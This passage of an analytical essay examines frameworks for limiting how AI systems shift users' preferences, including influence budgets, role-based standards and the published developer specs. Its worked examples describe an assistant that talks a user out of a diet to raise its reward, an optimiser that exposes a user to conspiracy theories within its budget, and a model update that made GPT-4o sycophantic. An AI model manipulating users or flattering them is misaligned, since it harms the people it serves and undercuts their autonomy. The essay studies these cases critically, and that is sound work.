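The *bounded influence* limit is the part of the framework that restricts how far a person moves. It compares the person's average preferences under the policy $\pi$ with their average preferences under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

$$\Delta_\theta(t; \pi, \pi_0) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

Here $d$ is some measure of distance. The policy passes if the gaps add up to no more than a budget $B$, and if no single gap exceeds $\delta_{\max}$:

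$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_\theta(t; \pi, \pi_0) \le B \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta_\theta(t; \pi, \pi_0) \le \delta_{\max} \text{ for all } t$$

Kanwal and Tran worry about a recommender that shows more and more short, fast videos until its users lose interest in anything long. Suppose Maya's interest in long articles is 6 on a ten-point scale and would stay there under the baseline. The designers set $B = 10$ and $\delta_{\max} = 2$, and consider two recommenders.

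| | Week 0 | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Sum of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Gradual recommender | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Sudden recommender | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Both recommenders stay within the budget, but the gradual one fails because Maya is three points from the baseline by week 3. The sudden one passes, even though it makes its whole change in a single week.

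Kanwal and Tran describe $\delta_{\max}$ as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula limits how far the person may be from the baseline at any time. To limit speed, it would have to measure how much that distance changes from week to week. The weekly change is at most 1 point for the gradual recommender and 2 for the sudden one, so a bound of 1.5 would reverse the two verdicts.

A lasting change also counts against the budget every week, even if the system does nothing more. Maya's two-point gap brings the sudden recommender's total to 10 in week 5 and 12 in week 6, so a policy that passes over four weeks fails over six. This may be reasonable for a harmful change, since the harm also lasts. But a tutor who gives a pupil a lifelong love of mathematics would eventually exceed any fixed budget, unless the pupil would have come to love it anyway or the tutor undid the change.

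#### When the average hides the change

The formula averages people's preferences before it measures the distance. Suppose a news feed moves half of its politically neutral users from 0 to −1 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the other half from 0 to 1. The average is still 0, so the measured influence is zero, although every user has moved. The measured influence is also zero for a single neutral person if the policy is equally likely to move them to −1 or to 1.

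A different distance measure $d$ would not help, because the two shifts have already cancelled out in the average. The DR-MDP definition of influence detects the change because it compares the probabilities of whole sequences of selves, but it shows only whether influence occurred. A designer could instead measure the distance between the two distributions. In this example, users have moved an average distance of 1.

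Comparing the distribution of users' views before and after still misses some changes. If a feed turned every left-wing user right-wing and the same number of right-wing users left-wing, the distribution would stay the same. Detecting this requires knowing what each user would have thought without the feed. An experiment that randomly assigns people to use the feed or not can estimate its effect on a group, but nobody can observe the same person both with and without it.

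Such experiments are still useful. Kanwal and Tran cite one from before the 2018 US elections that directly compared Facebook use with a baseline of no access. People who lost access consumed less news, became less politically polarised and reported higher well-being. An average of everyone's political position could have missed the effect on polarisation.

#### What the budget leaves out

The comparison between $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ doesn't account for the interface. If both policies run on an app with endless scrolling, the effect of the scrolling appears on both sides of the comparison, so it adds no penalty. Kanwal and Tran want designers to govern the interface as well, so the comparison should include a baseline interface.

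Measuring how far someone's preferences have moved also requires deciding how much each preference counts. Unless designers weight them differently, a two-point shift in someone's taste in films counts as much toward the limit as a two-point shift in how much they care about their children. Designers could base the weights on the layers, with values counting for more than passing wants, but Kanwal and Tran don't specify any weights.

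A budget of zero avoids these choices but allows very little. With inaction as the baseline, it forbids every policy that changes a person's average preferences. This is close to the ban on influence that Carroll and colleagues considered, except that it would still allow the feed that pushes half of its users one way and half the other.

### No worsening of factual beliefs

*Epistemic integrity* concerns the beliefs that affect what a person wants. For each such belief $b^{(j)}$, the expected error must not grow:

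$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{E}(b_{t+1}^{(j)})\big] \le \mathcal{E}(b_t^{(j)})$$

The error $\mathcal{E}$ could be the Brier score, the squared gap between a person's probability and the truth. When Alice thought she had a 60% chance of being ill but was well, her error was $0.6^2 = 0.36$. Her doctor's call lowered her estimate to 2% and her error to 0.0004. A forged letter that raised her estimate to 90% would have raised her error to 0.81, so an assistant could not send one, even if it led her to eat a healthier diet.

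Kanwal and Tran apply this limit only to factual errors, not to moral disagreements. They advise caution where the evidence is poor. In their earlier research, inaccurate folk theories shaped students' preferences about education, and correcting the theories changed those preferences. So an assistant can respect this limit and still influence people a great deal.

This seems the most useful of the five limits, because designers can often check facts without deciding which of a person's selves is right. It still allows an assistant to present only the true considerations that favor one side. It could also be too strict for teaching, because the formula applies to each belief separately and at every step. A simplified picture of the atom, for example, may give pupils one false belief that helps them correct several others later.

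### Keeping options open

Kanwal and Tran want a system to avoid relying heavily on its best guess when it is unsure what a person wants, or when the person's preferences are unstable or in conflict. The less confident the system is, the more it should preserve the person's ability to shape their own future. They call this *empowerment under uncertainty* but give no formula for it.

Other researchers often measure empowerment by how much information a person's actions carry about what happens next. If four choices reliably lead to four different outcomes, empowerment is two bits, and if all four lead to the same outcome, it is zero. Kanwal and Tran add that a person should keep the ability to learn and to change their mind, as well as the ability to affect the world. A system that left every shop open to Alice but made her incapable of wanting anything new would therefore have failed.

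Counting options is a crude way to measure freedom, since forty brands of cereal would count for more than one decent job offer. People also sometimes want fewer options. In *Moving from the Empirically Testable to the Merely Plausible* (2014), the economist David George recalls feeling better off with a smaller choice, and suggests that removing an option can also remove the wish for it. Alice might ask her assistant to hide every fast-food advertisement for this reason. An assistant that was unsure about her preferences would have grounds to refuse, because she might want the burgers later.

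A system also has to know that it is uncertain. If it is confidently wrong about someone, this limit doesn't restrain it.

### When no policy passes

Inaction always passes UD, so a designer who uses UD can be sure that at least one policy is acceptable. The five limits, however, can rule out every policy. Suppose Victor's cousin keeps sending him false claims about a vaccine. If the assistant does nothing, Victor's estimate of the probability that the vaccine is dangerous rises from 30% to 40%, and his error rises from 0.09 to 0.16. Inaction therefore breaks the limit on beliefs. If the assistant corrects him, he loses interest in his cousin's campaign, which shifts his preferences by 3 points when the budget allows 2. If the assistant has no other options, the limits forbid everything it can do.

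The trouble arises because the limit on beliefs compares Victor with his earlier self, while the influence budget compares him with the baseline. Kanwal and Tran say that a system should not worsen people's errors, and doing nothing doesn't worsen Victor's. Comparing his error with what it would have been if the system had done nothing would match that aim better.

If designers treated conflict and regret in the same way, inaction would always pass all the limits that have formulas. The framework would then share the feature that Kanwal and Tran criticized in ParetoUD. The two would still differ in which actions they permit besides inaction, since the framework gives no possible self a veto, and a generous budget would allow tutors and trainers.

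### The goal inside the limits

Within the limits, the system pursues true well-being, which Kanwal and Tran say includes both objective aspects of a good life and the satisfaction of preferences. This is a privileged standard, like the ratings of an ideal self. Someone must decide how to weigh Derek's original ambition against his later misery to give his life as a poet a single score, and they need a view of what makes a life good to score the objective aspects. The limits don't settle these questions, though they do bound the damage from a bad answer.

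An optimising system will also use whatever room the limits leave if doing so raises its estimate. Suppose designers estimate Bob's well-being by adding up his ratings at each moment, count natural Bob as 0 and influenced Bob as 1 when they measure distance, and impose no other limits. Over ten steps, inaction scores 100, while exposing Bob to conspiracy theories in the last $k$ steps scores $90k - 100$ and uses $k$ points of budget. With a budget of 2, inaction is the better choice, because two exposures score only 80. With a budget of 3, the system leaves Bob alone for seven steps and then exposes him three times, for a score of 170. The outcome therefore depends on one point of budget, and the framework does not specify what the budget should be.

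### Who sets the numbers?

Kanwal and Tran present the framework as a sketch and say that the five limits are not the only correct ones. They leave open how to divide preferences into layers, how to measure conflict, distance and error, how large the tolerances and budget should be, and which baseline to use. They say that each of these choices involves both empirical assumptions and value judgements.

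They also mention technical difficulties. Designers would need to learn how people's preferences develop over long periods, and algorithms would have to plan the interface along with the system's actions. They suggest matching these demands to the system's power, so that a system with limited and temporary influence could use a simpler model.

Limits on how far a system may change each person don't protect groups, either. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that recommender systems make people's consumption more alike, and that generative AI improves individual creative works but makes them less varied overall. If a million people each shifted slightly in the same direction, all could stay within their individual limits, yet the combined effect could decide an election.

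It also matters who has the power to choose the numbers. George (2001) argues in *Unpreferred Preferences* that markets fail at shaping preferences because people have no recognised property rights in their own. By their own judgment, people's preferences change too rarely for the better and too often for the worse. A company doesn't compensate its users for giving them a craving they would rather not have. An influence budget could work like a cap on pollution, but not if the company it restricts also sets it.

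### Preferences about preferences about preferences

Kanwal and Tran call their five limits meta-preferences, a term they credit to Franklin and colleagues. But Franklin and colleagues use it for a person's preferences about their own preferences. They have a separate term, *preference-change preferences*, for wishes about the method of change, such as not wanting an app to influence one subliminally. The five limits resemble such wishes, but designers impose them on everyone, so the coherence limit would apply even to a novelist who treasures her inner conflicts.

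Basing the limits on each person's own meta-preferences would respect such differences, but Spizzirri objects that meta-preferences are values too, and people's meta-preferences conflict just as their other values do. Choosing between conflicting meta-preferences requires another standard, which also needs justification, and this regress either stops at an arbitrary point or continues forever.

There are realistic examples of the higher levels. Franklin and colleagues treat the wish to have consistent ethics as a third-order preference. *Learning (meta-)preferences*, an online post on how AI systems could learn people's values, describes someone who wants to stop procrastinating, which is a second-order preference, but also wants to protect their imagination, which may need some idle time. This third-order preference could overrule part of the wish to stop procrastinating. In the post, higher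 orders take precedence, but only because it is unclear how to weigh the levels against each other.

One reply is that higher-order preferences change less often than ordinary ones, so a designer could stop at a level that rarely changes and use it to judge the levels below. Schnellenbach (2018), in *Evolving hierarchical preferences and behavioral economic policies*, challenges this assumption. Higher-order preferences may also change with experience, and they may be inconsistent with one another because they come from different kinds of reasoning.

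Perfect stability would not make a meta-preference right. Someone might wish all their life that they felt less pity for strangers. Stability would make the designer's target easier to hit, but it would not explain why that target should count, which is Spizzirri's question.

George defends meta-preferences on other grounds, as an alternative to models that divide a person into competing selves. In those models, a far-sighted self may gain while a short-sighted one loses, and it is impossible to say whether the individual is better off. But if the person prefers to have one of the two preferences, moving towards it is a gain for the whole person. George (1998), in *Coping Rationally with Unpreferred Preferences*, adds that under the two-selves model there is good reason to let an earlier self restrict a later one only when the later self's ability to act rationally is clearly compromised.

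This works well for Alice if she wishes she didn't crave a burger even while she craves one. Her assistant can then use this meta-preference, because she holds it in both states of mind. This approach doesn't work when the meta-preference also changes. For example, natural Bob may be glad he doesn't want conspiracy theories, while influenced Bob may be glad he does.

Any criterion has to stop somewhere, so the regress is less damaging to a framework that, like this one, admits its limits are a choice. Spizzirri sees the main danger as *closure*, the point at which a specification stops responding to the process it governs, but accepts that closed specifications are often adequate for narrow, supervised tools. That danger is a reason to let people revise the limits on an assistant that shapes its users' lives over many years. But by the time they do, the assistant may have influenced which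 revisions they want, so people who don't use it should probably have a say too.

### Bob and Diana

If the theories are false, exposure to them would increase natural Bob's error. The limit on beliefs therefore means the system must not expose him to them, however large the influence budget and however much influenced Bob would approve. If he would join in only for the company, without believing anything false, that limit doesn't apply, and protecting him depends on the influence budget.

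If Bob is already a believer when the system first encounters him, the limit on beliefs no longer helps, because it forbids only an increase in his error and more exposure keeps the error the same. The influence budget protects him better. With inaction as the baseline, Bob would recover after one step, so every further step as a believer uses a point, and a budget below 10 rules out exposing him throughout ten steps. But if the designers reset the budget every three steps and allow 3 points each time, the system can keep him a believer indefinitely.

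Diana's trainer tells her nothing false, and she endorses the workout afterwards, when she is energised. If exercise matters to her in her deeper layers, getting her to want it tonight also reduces her inner conflict. The trainer may therefore nudge her, provided the budget is large enough. Its estimate of her well-being determines whether it should.

If the budget counts Bob's and Diana's changes equally, ten steps of nudging use as much of it as ten steps of conspiracy theories. Weighting changes by layer could separate the two cases, since tiredness changes what Diana wants for an evening, while Bob's conversion may reach his commitments and values. If a shift in wants used 1 point per step and a deeper shift used 10, a budget of 10 would allow ten nudges but only one step of Bob's conversion. The designers would have to choose those weights, and they would be tempted to choose ones that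 give the verdicts they expect.

None of the five limits depends on whether Diana agreed to have a trainer. A trainer she hired and one her employer forced on her could have the same effect on her preferences and beliefs, and both would pass all five.

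## Standards set by the assistant's role

A trainer Diana hired herself seems to owe her something different from a trainer her employer forced on her. Tan and colleagues base their proposal on such differences. They argue that an AI system should meet the standards that fit its social role, and that the people with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. The system would still learn what Diana likes, but it would no longer aim to maximise the satisfaction of her preferences.

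### Why not preferences?

Tan and colleagues start from how people arrive at a preference, which is only a ranking of one option above another. On their account, people construct these rankings from reasons and values in three stages: they evaluate the options by separate standards, weigh those evaluations against each other where they can, and then decide. Alice might judge a burger bad for her health and good for her evening with friends. If she weighs these judgements differently on Friday than on Tuesday, her ranking reverses although neither judgement has changed. A record of her rankings alone can't be used to distinguish this reversal from one caused by a change in what she cares about.

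Weighing preferences does not always produce a ranking. For example, someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. They may find neither option better and also not find them equally good, but a reward function has to rank one above the other or treat them as equal.

Informed preferences don't settle the matter either, because two equally well-informed selves can still disagree. Tan and colleagues think that averaging a person's selves overlooks the practical unity that makes those selves one person.

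Expected utility theory, the usual candidate for a theory of rationality, doesn't settle which preferences to follow. Under this theory, a rational agent chooses whatever has the best average outcome by its own preferences. The theory requires those preferences to be consistent with each other, but it doesn't determine which ones are acceptable. Influenced Bob can satisfy it perfectly, and so can a system that does nothing, because some utility function always ranks doing nothing highest.

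These steps show that something besides preferences has to decide which preferences count, but not that it should be a social role. Gabriel, for instance, has argued for asking what an AI system morally ought to do. Tan and colleagues prefer roles mainly because it is far from clear how to apply such abstract principles, whereas people can already judge whether an assistant is a good one. They think RLHF works this way in practice. Raters usually judge how well an answer followed the instructions, or whether it was truthful, rather than how much they would enjoy it, so their ratings are evidence about whether the answer meets a standard.

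### An assistant that prefers easy instructions

A system that maximises a score may also have a reason to change what people ask of it. Let $c_t$ be the instruction in force at step $t$. A system that cares about its total score over a whole course of events $\xi$ has the objective

$$U(\xi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(s_t, c_t).$$

Suppose Alice's assistant scores 3 each day it helps her keep to her diet, because she complains, and 9 each day it orders whatever she wants. Over 30 days, it scores 90 if she stays on the diet. If it spends the first day talking her out of the diet, it scores $3 + 29 \times 9 = 264$. The assistant can therefore score higher without disobeying her, by getting her to change her instruction.

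Tan and colleagues suggest removing this incentive by giving the system gaps in its preferences. It would rank two outcomes only when the same instructions apply at the same times in both. During 30 days of dieting, it would prefer good salads to bad ones, but it would have no preference between 30 days of dieting and one day of dieting followed by 29 of burgers. It would then have no reason to undermine her diet, but also no reason to protect it, so it could still wear down her resolve by accident. Tan and colleagues also admit that nobody yet knows how to build such gaps into a system at scale.

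### One request, four roles

Tan and colleagues don't work through a case where someone tries to override an earlier wish, but their proposal suggests different answers for different systems.

| System | Earlier wish | Tonight's request | What a good one would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths tutor | Don't give me the answers | Just tell me the answer | Offer a hint, and explain the answer after a real attempt |
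| Personal trainer | Push me when I'm tired | Leave me alone | Urge once more, then accept a refusal |
| News recommender | No celebrity gossip | Show me the gossip | Show it, without an argument |
| General assistant | Refuse me unhealthy food | Order me a burger | Ask whether the earlier wish still stands, then follow the answer |

The tutor has the most reason to resist a request for answers, because a pupil who gets every answer on request isn't being tutored. The pupil's earlier wish and the purpose of the job both favor resisting. People don't use a news recommender to improve their character, so one that argued with a user's request would be overstepping. It should still wait for an actual request, since a single click on a gossip headline is weak evidence that the user has withdrawn an earlier instruction.

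The role of a general assistant gives the least guidance, because the assistant may be Alice's tutor in the afternoon and her waiter in the evening, and a good tutor would treat a request for something she swore off quite differently from a good waiter. Alice first asked the assistant to act as something like a dietitian, and now she is asking it to stop. Roles therefore set clearer standards for narrow systems, which have limited influence on people, than for assistants that people use for years.

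Tan and colleagues describe how a good general assistant would behave. It doesn't assume it knows what someone wants, or that a preference from one setting carries over to another. It helps people make hard choices with good information and stays neutral about which option is best. It recognises that someone's values can take priority over their immediate requests, and lets those values change in acceptable ways without manipulating or restricting them. It also takes other people into account, so it might try to dissuade an angry user from harming someone.

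ParetoUD required the system to persuade Taylor to become either a cook or a teacher. A good assistant would stay neutral on such a hard choice, describing both careers and leaving the decision to Taylor. The drawback is that Taylor might stay stuck, which all three of Taylor's selves rate as the worst outcome.

A good assistant would first try to find out why Alice has changed her mind. If her doctor has called with better news, the assistant can order the food. If her values have really changed, it should accept that too. In the second version of her story, the assistant soothed her worries to keep her satisfied. This was manipulation, so the assistant fails the standard no matter how satisfied she is.

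The difficult case is when Alice is merely hungry and still wants the burger after the assistant reminds her of her earlier wish. Her values can take priority over her immediate request, but the assistant is also supposed to respect her autonomy. Tan and colleagues don't explain which consideration should prevail.

### Recording the reasons as well

An assistant that gives priority to Alice's values needs a way to represent them. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes *thick models of value*. Preference data does not distinguish values from habits, addictions and social pressure. A person who puts career before relationships looks the same in the data whether they are ambitious or their family is pushing them.

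A thick model would also contain reasons and links between values. It could record that someone cares about honesty because it makes trust possible, or about health so they can be there for their children. It would restrict what can count as a value, much as a grammar restricts what can count as a sentence without choosing anyone's words. One version represents a value by what a person pays attention to when choosing.

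Edelman and colleagues mention an assistant that infers that a user asking about health means "vitality and joy" rather than the longest possible life. If Alice meant that too, long dinners with friends may serve the same value as her diet did, and her two selves disagree less than their orders suggest. But if she wanted to live to see her grandchildren grow up, the conflict is real. A ranking of burgers and salads would be the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

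The reasons could also help to tell improvements from other changes. Edelman and colleagues distinguish changes that come from reconsidering what is important, and that the person would endorse after further reflection, from drift caused by outside pressure or manipulation. Alice might realize that she had wanted health for the sake of a good life, and that friendship is part of one. Her new priority would then keep what was right in the old one and add what was missing. If she drops the diet because her friends tease her about it, the change has no such connection to her old priority, even if she orders the same food. Edelman and colleagues make the same point about societies. In a model that contains only preferences, the rejection of slavery looks like an arbitrary shift, because the model leaves out the reasons that made it progress.

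But people are good at finding reasons after the fact. Influenced Bob could say that he has always valued truth and has finally learned to distrust the authorities. He might endorse this change after any amount of reflection, especially if he reflects with other believers. A thick model would at least show that both Bobs value truth, so their disagreement is about the evidence.

Edelman and colleagues object that theories of informed preference depend on outside judgements about what counts as full information. Their own proposal also needs outside judgements, to distinguish values from addictions and fads, but it makes those judgements easier for other people to inspect. They describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

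### What the developers have published

AI companies have written their standards in ordinary prose, a method that Edelman and colleagues criticise because vague principles need constant patching as new situations arise. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version of the company's standards, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI organised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

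According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, OpenAI wants its models to consider both what users want now and how they might respond to relevant information or a chance to think. For example, a model can point out that someone may regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of their eventual view "as a decision the user has already made". This resembles Yudkowsky's rule for humans, under which an informed refusal stands.

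OpenAI also includes an example very close to Alice's case. A user asks the model to keep them from ordering sweets on impulse, and later asks for a chocolate lava cake. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* says the model should ask one question and place the order if the user confirms the exception. It should not ask about cupcakes for their child's class, since the instruction did not cover those. thezvi adds that users who mention the earlier instruction when they ask for the cake have already overridden it, so they get the cake straight away.

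In thezvi's view, users should be able to bind themselves more firmly than this, or at least make the override considerably harder. That seems right for Alice, because her first instruction anticipated exactly this request and one question won't stop a hungry person for long. But under a firmer rule, the assistant would refuse an adult her own choice of dinner, and it couldn't easily tell whether she was hungry or had changed her values. Letting users choose a delay in advance, such as the day's notice suggested earlier for Alice, would be a reasonable compromise.

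Several other examples limit how a model may use what it knows about someone. A user who has called themselves a committed Democrat should still get both sides' arguments about a Supreme Court decision. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer such a request from what it thinks they want to hear. The model may compare job offers using priorities the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it shows these assumptions and lets the user correct them. Clubic also mentions a rule against pushing a paid subscription on free users who say they are short of money and only need coding tips and email help. The October 2025 version of the Spec told models not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance.

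Anthropic's equivalent is its constitution for the Claude models, revised in January 2026. thezvi contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. Anthropic wants Claude to attend to people's underlying goals and long-term well-being as well as their immediate wishes, without being paternalistic. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, so Claude can write code for someone who doesn't want to learn programming. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it and encourage them to find other sources of support too. Claude should influence beliefs only by legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument, and Anthropic treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign.

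UD allowed the system that frightened Charlie into drinking more water, but the disclosure test would rule it out. It is hard to imagine the system telling him, "I've made you anxious so that you'll drink more." The test for reliance is weaker because a person's reflective endorsement may itself result from the reliance, as with the man who came to prefer an AI companion to human company.

These documents describe the companies' aims. OpenAI concedes that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. In its own tests of earlier models, OpenAI measured overall compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. An overall rate doesn't show how often a model breaks the rules that matter most for changing preferences. *SpecEval* (2025) reports that an update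 in April 2025 made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, although the Spec prohibited sycophancy.

### Who negotiates?

Tan and colleagues want standards that the stakeholders could agree on, which may mean giving some people more say than others. To judge harm, developers could rely mainly on the raters it would affect most directly. Copyright holders could have a veto over the use of their work, even if most users would enjoy the results. By the same reasoning, people with eating disorders might have a veto over certain kinds of encouragement from an AI fitness trainer.

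Current practice is some distance from this. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it hopes more people will understand AI and help shape it. It argues that a public document gives people something concrete to examine, question and improve, and it invites comments. But being able to comment on a standard doesn't give people the power to reject it. In the October revision, OpenAI dropped an instruction to love humanity, which it classed as style guidance. When thezvi objected that this was not a matter of style, OpenAI was not obliged to act on the objection.

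A company can also influence which standard applies by choosing what to call its product. A good salesman may use persuasion that would be improper in a doctor. If the developers of a shopping assistant describe it as a salesman, it could meet the standard for its role while talking its users into wanting things. The stakeholders would therefore have to agree on which roles AI systems may take, as well as how to perform them.

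### When the standard changes

Standards for roles change, often for the better. Doctors once commonly hid cancer diagnoses from patients, believing this was best for them, and few people would now call that good medicine. An assistant that learned the old standard and could not revise it would have continued a bad practice.

OpenAI's standard changes much faster than a profession's. *SpecEval* records that the company first released the Spec in May 2024 and revised it twice in the first four months of 2025. The October 2026 version replaced one from August. If Alice gave her instruction under one version, a later version could change how strictly her assistant must follow it, and she might never find out. It would be fairer to tell users when a revision affects an instruction they have already given.

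AI systems may also influence the people who negotiate these standards. Someone who grows up with assistants that always give in may come to think that good assistants do so. Their agreement to that standard would have the same weakness as influenced Bob's approval of conspiracy theories. Professional standards have always had this problem to some degree, since patients learn what to expect from doctors by visiting them, but an AI system can interact with millions of people, far more than any one doctor sees.

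### A weighting by another name

OpenAI's rule about sweets weighs one self against another, although a role standard may seem to avoid doing so. It lets the self who asks for the cake decide, after the assistant asks one question on behalf of the self who wanted to avoid it. This is close to the myopic rule and has a similar weakness. If an assistant has gradually worn down Alice's interest in her health, the changed Alice can still confirm the order. The rules against manipulation are supposed to prevent this, but they depend on someone noticing the manipulation, and small effects over many conversations are easy to miss.

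So a general assistant still needs a rule for weighing a person's earlier and later preferences, and its role helps to choose one. A tutor can reasonably give a pupil's earlier wish more weight than a waiter gives a diner's, because of what each is there to do. A designer can apply such a standard without knowing whether Diana's annoyance when tired is stronger than her regret when energised. The designer can also make the standard public, so that people know before they start how an assistant will treat a change of mind. A company has no comparable reason for choosing one set of weights over another in the weighted averages discussed earlier.

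### Bob and Diana

A news feed's job does not include converting readers to conspiracy theories, so the feed should not try to convert natural Bob. If he is already a believer when he starts using the feed, the standards of good journalism still rule out presenting falsehoods to him as news, however highly he would rate them, so he has a chance to recover. The Model Spec allows a general assistant to explain the conspiracy theorists' perspective if Bob asks for it, but the assistant shouldn't assume from his history that this is all he wants to hear. Bob would have less protection if the people negotiating the standard decided that a feed's only purpose is to entertain.

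Diana's trainer should nudge her, because urging reluctant clients is part of a trainer's job, but it should stop for the evening when she clearly refuses. A trainer imposed by her employer would need her agreement, or at least terms that the employees had helped to negotiate, before it could nudge her in the same way. The role doesn't settle how many refusals should count as a change of mind. If Diana refused every evening for a month, a good human trainer would ask her, probably in the morning, whether she still wanted to be a client.

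## An experiment on changing moral judgements

If Diana refuses her trainer every evening for a month, she may have stopped liking exercise, or she may just be tired every evening. To interpret a series of answers like hers, it helps to know how much people's answers vary when nobody is trying to change them. *Moral Change or Noise?*, published in the proceedings of the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in March 2026, measured this variation in participants' decisions about which of two patients should receive the only available kidney.

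### The same patients, days apart

In each session, members of the public saw 60 pairs of hypothetical patients and chose one patient from each pair. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependants, past serious crimes and the years of life a transplant would add.

The researchers invited people to five sessions, about two days apart. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions, and the results cover only them. Those who dropped out may have been less consistent in their answers, so the true rate of changed answers could be higher.

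Six pairs came up twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people would not recognise them. In one of the easier pairs, five more years of life favoured one patient, and the other seven features favoured the other. In one of the hardest, each patient was ahead on four features. For example, one had waited longer and had no criminal record, while the other had more dependants and would live longer with the kidney.

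On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and did so more often on hard pairs. People who took more features into account were also less consistent.

This measure doesn't distinguish a change of mind from indecision. Someone who picks A five times and then B five times gets the same score as someone who alternates between them, because both give each answer half the time.

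Carelessness probably explains little of the wavering. In smaller, earlier work, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, which analysed 52 people, a window asked participants to confirm every choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They still gave inconsistent answers to the hard pairs 12–14% of the time. They wavered most between patients whom their other answers ranked almost equally. Boerstler and colleagues point out that people may just be indifferent between such patients. Someone who finds two patients equally deserving can choose differently on different days without changing any of their views.

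### A separate model for each session

To find out whether people also changed how they decided, the researchers behind *Moral Change or Noise?* fitted a statistical model to each person's 60 answers in each session. The model gives every feature a weight and predicts which patient the person would choose. The researchers then compared the predictions of a person's session models on 10,000 random pairs of patients, correcting for the agreement that chance would produce:

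$$\text{model stability} = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}$$

If two models agree on 85% of the pairs and chance alone would give 50%, their stability is 0.7. Stability fell as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak, at −0.12.

Such models would disagree somewhat even if nobody changed, because 60 answers don't determine the weights exactly. Boerstler and colleagues estimated this effect by simulating a chooser who always applied the same rules. In their larger study, one type of model agreed across sessions on 88.6% of pairs for the simulated chooser and 79.6% for real people. Models of two different people agreed on 73.4%. So more than half of the disagreement across sessions in real people would appear without any change in them. The remaining nine points could reflect new priorities, or occasional slips by people whose priorities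 stayed the same. The decline in agreement over time is better evidence of real change, since slips should affect neighbouring and distant sessions about equally.

The researchers divided the 404 participants at the median on each measure.

| | Model stayed similar | Model shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Answers steady | 147 people | 49 people |
| Answers wavered | 55 people | 153 people |

People with steady answers tended to simplify over the sessions, relying more and more on the feature they already considered most important. The 55 people whose answers varied but whose models did not change kept using many features and weighted them much as before. The 153 whose answers and models both changed also used many features, but they reweighted them from session to session and answered faster than the 55. For these 153, the researchers report a correlation of 0.74 between the session number and the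 total shift in weights. A positive correlation is expected, because the total adds up every shift so far and can only grow.

People who simplified may have been tired or worked out what mattered to them. If people who wavered haven't formed their preferences yet, the researchers suggest showing them more cases and following the preferences they end up with. If they prefer to consider every case afresh because so much is at stake, a system could follow their current preferences and point out the inconsistencies.

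Choices alone can't show which explanation is right for a given participant. Those who finished all five sessions described their strategies at the end, but people with steady answers tended to report that more features had mattered than the few their choices reflected. The experiment also lasted only two weeks, and answering 300 questions about kidneys may itself change how someone thinks about them.

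### What instability does to predictions

The researchers trained neural networks to predict each person's choices from that person's other answers. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable on both measures than for the 147 who were stable on both. A version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers together had a gap of only 5 points, but it predicted every group worse than the individual networks did.

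Predictions also got worse as the training data aged. For one type of network trained on the first session, the fitted error rate started at about 24% for the least stable group and 14% for the most stable. Each doubling of the number of questions since training added about 0.8 percentage points for the least stable group and 0.4 for the most stable. Over two weeks, therefore, a person's initial predictability affected the error rate much more than the age of the training data did, though this could be different over several years.

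Better prediction would not solve the designer's problem, though. If people chose differently in the last session because they were tired, a network that predicted those choices perfectly would reproduce the effects of their tiredness.

### Four ways to use new answers

Suppose someone picks patient A over patient B in 8 of 10 early answers and in 3 of 10 late ones. A hospital wants an AI system to represent this person's view. The system could use the 20 answers in at least four ways.

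| Rule | Result | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Pool all answers | 55% for A | The earlier and later selves have equal standing |
| Favour recent answers | 30% for A | The person has learned something, or has changed legitimately |
| Treat variation as noise | Probably A | One settled preference lies behind all 20 answers |
| Ask again after reflection | Depends on the reply | The person has the authority to interpret their own change |

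Pooling counts 11 choices of A out of 20. This is a weighted average with equal weights, so it suits a designer who thinks neither self has a better claim. It is also what a developer gets by mixing old and new data without thinking about how to weight them.

The 30% comes from ignoring the early answers altogether. A milder version gives each early answer a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, so the share for A is

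$$\frac{8w + 3}{10w + 10}.$$

If $w$ is below 2/3, B comes out ahead. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) builds a similar discount into a method for training language models on timestamped preferences, and the method becomes ordinary pooling as the discount disappears. A developer could choose the discount that best predicts the person's next answer. That would be useful for prediction, but it wouldn't show that the earlier answers were mistaken.

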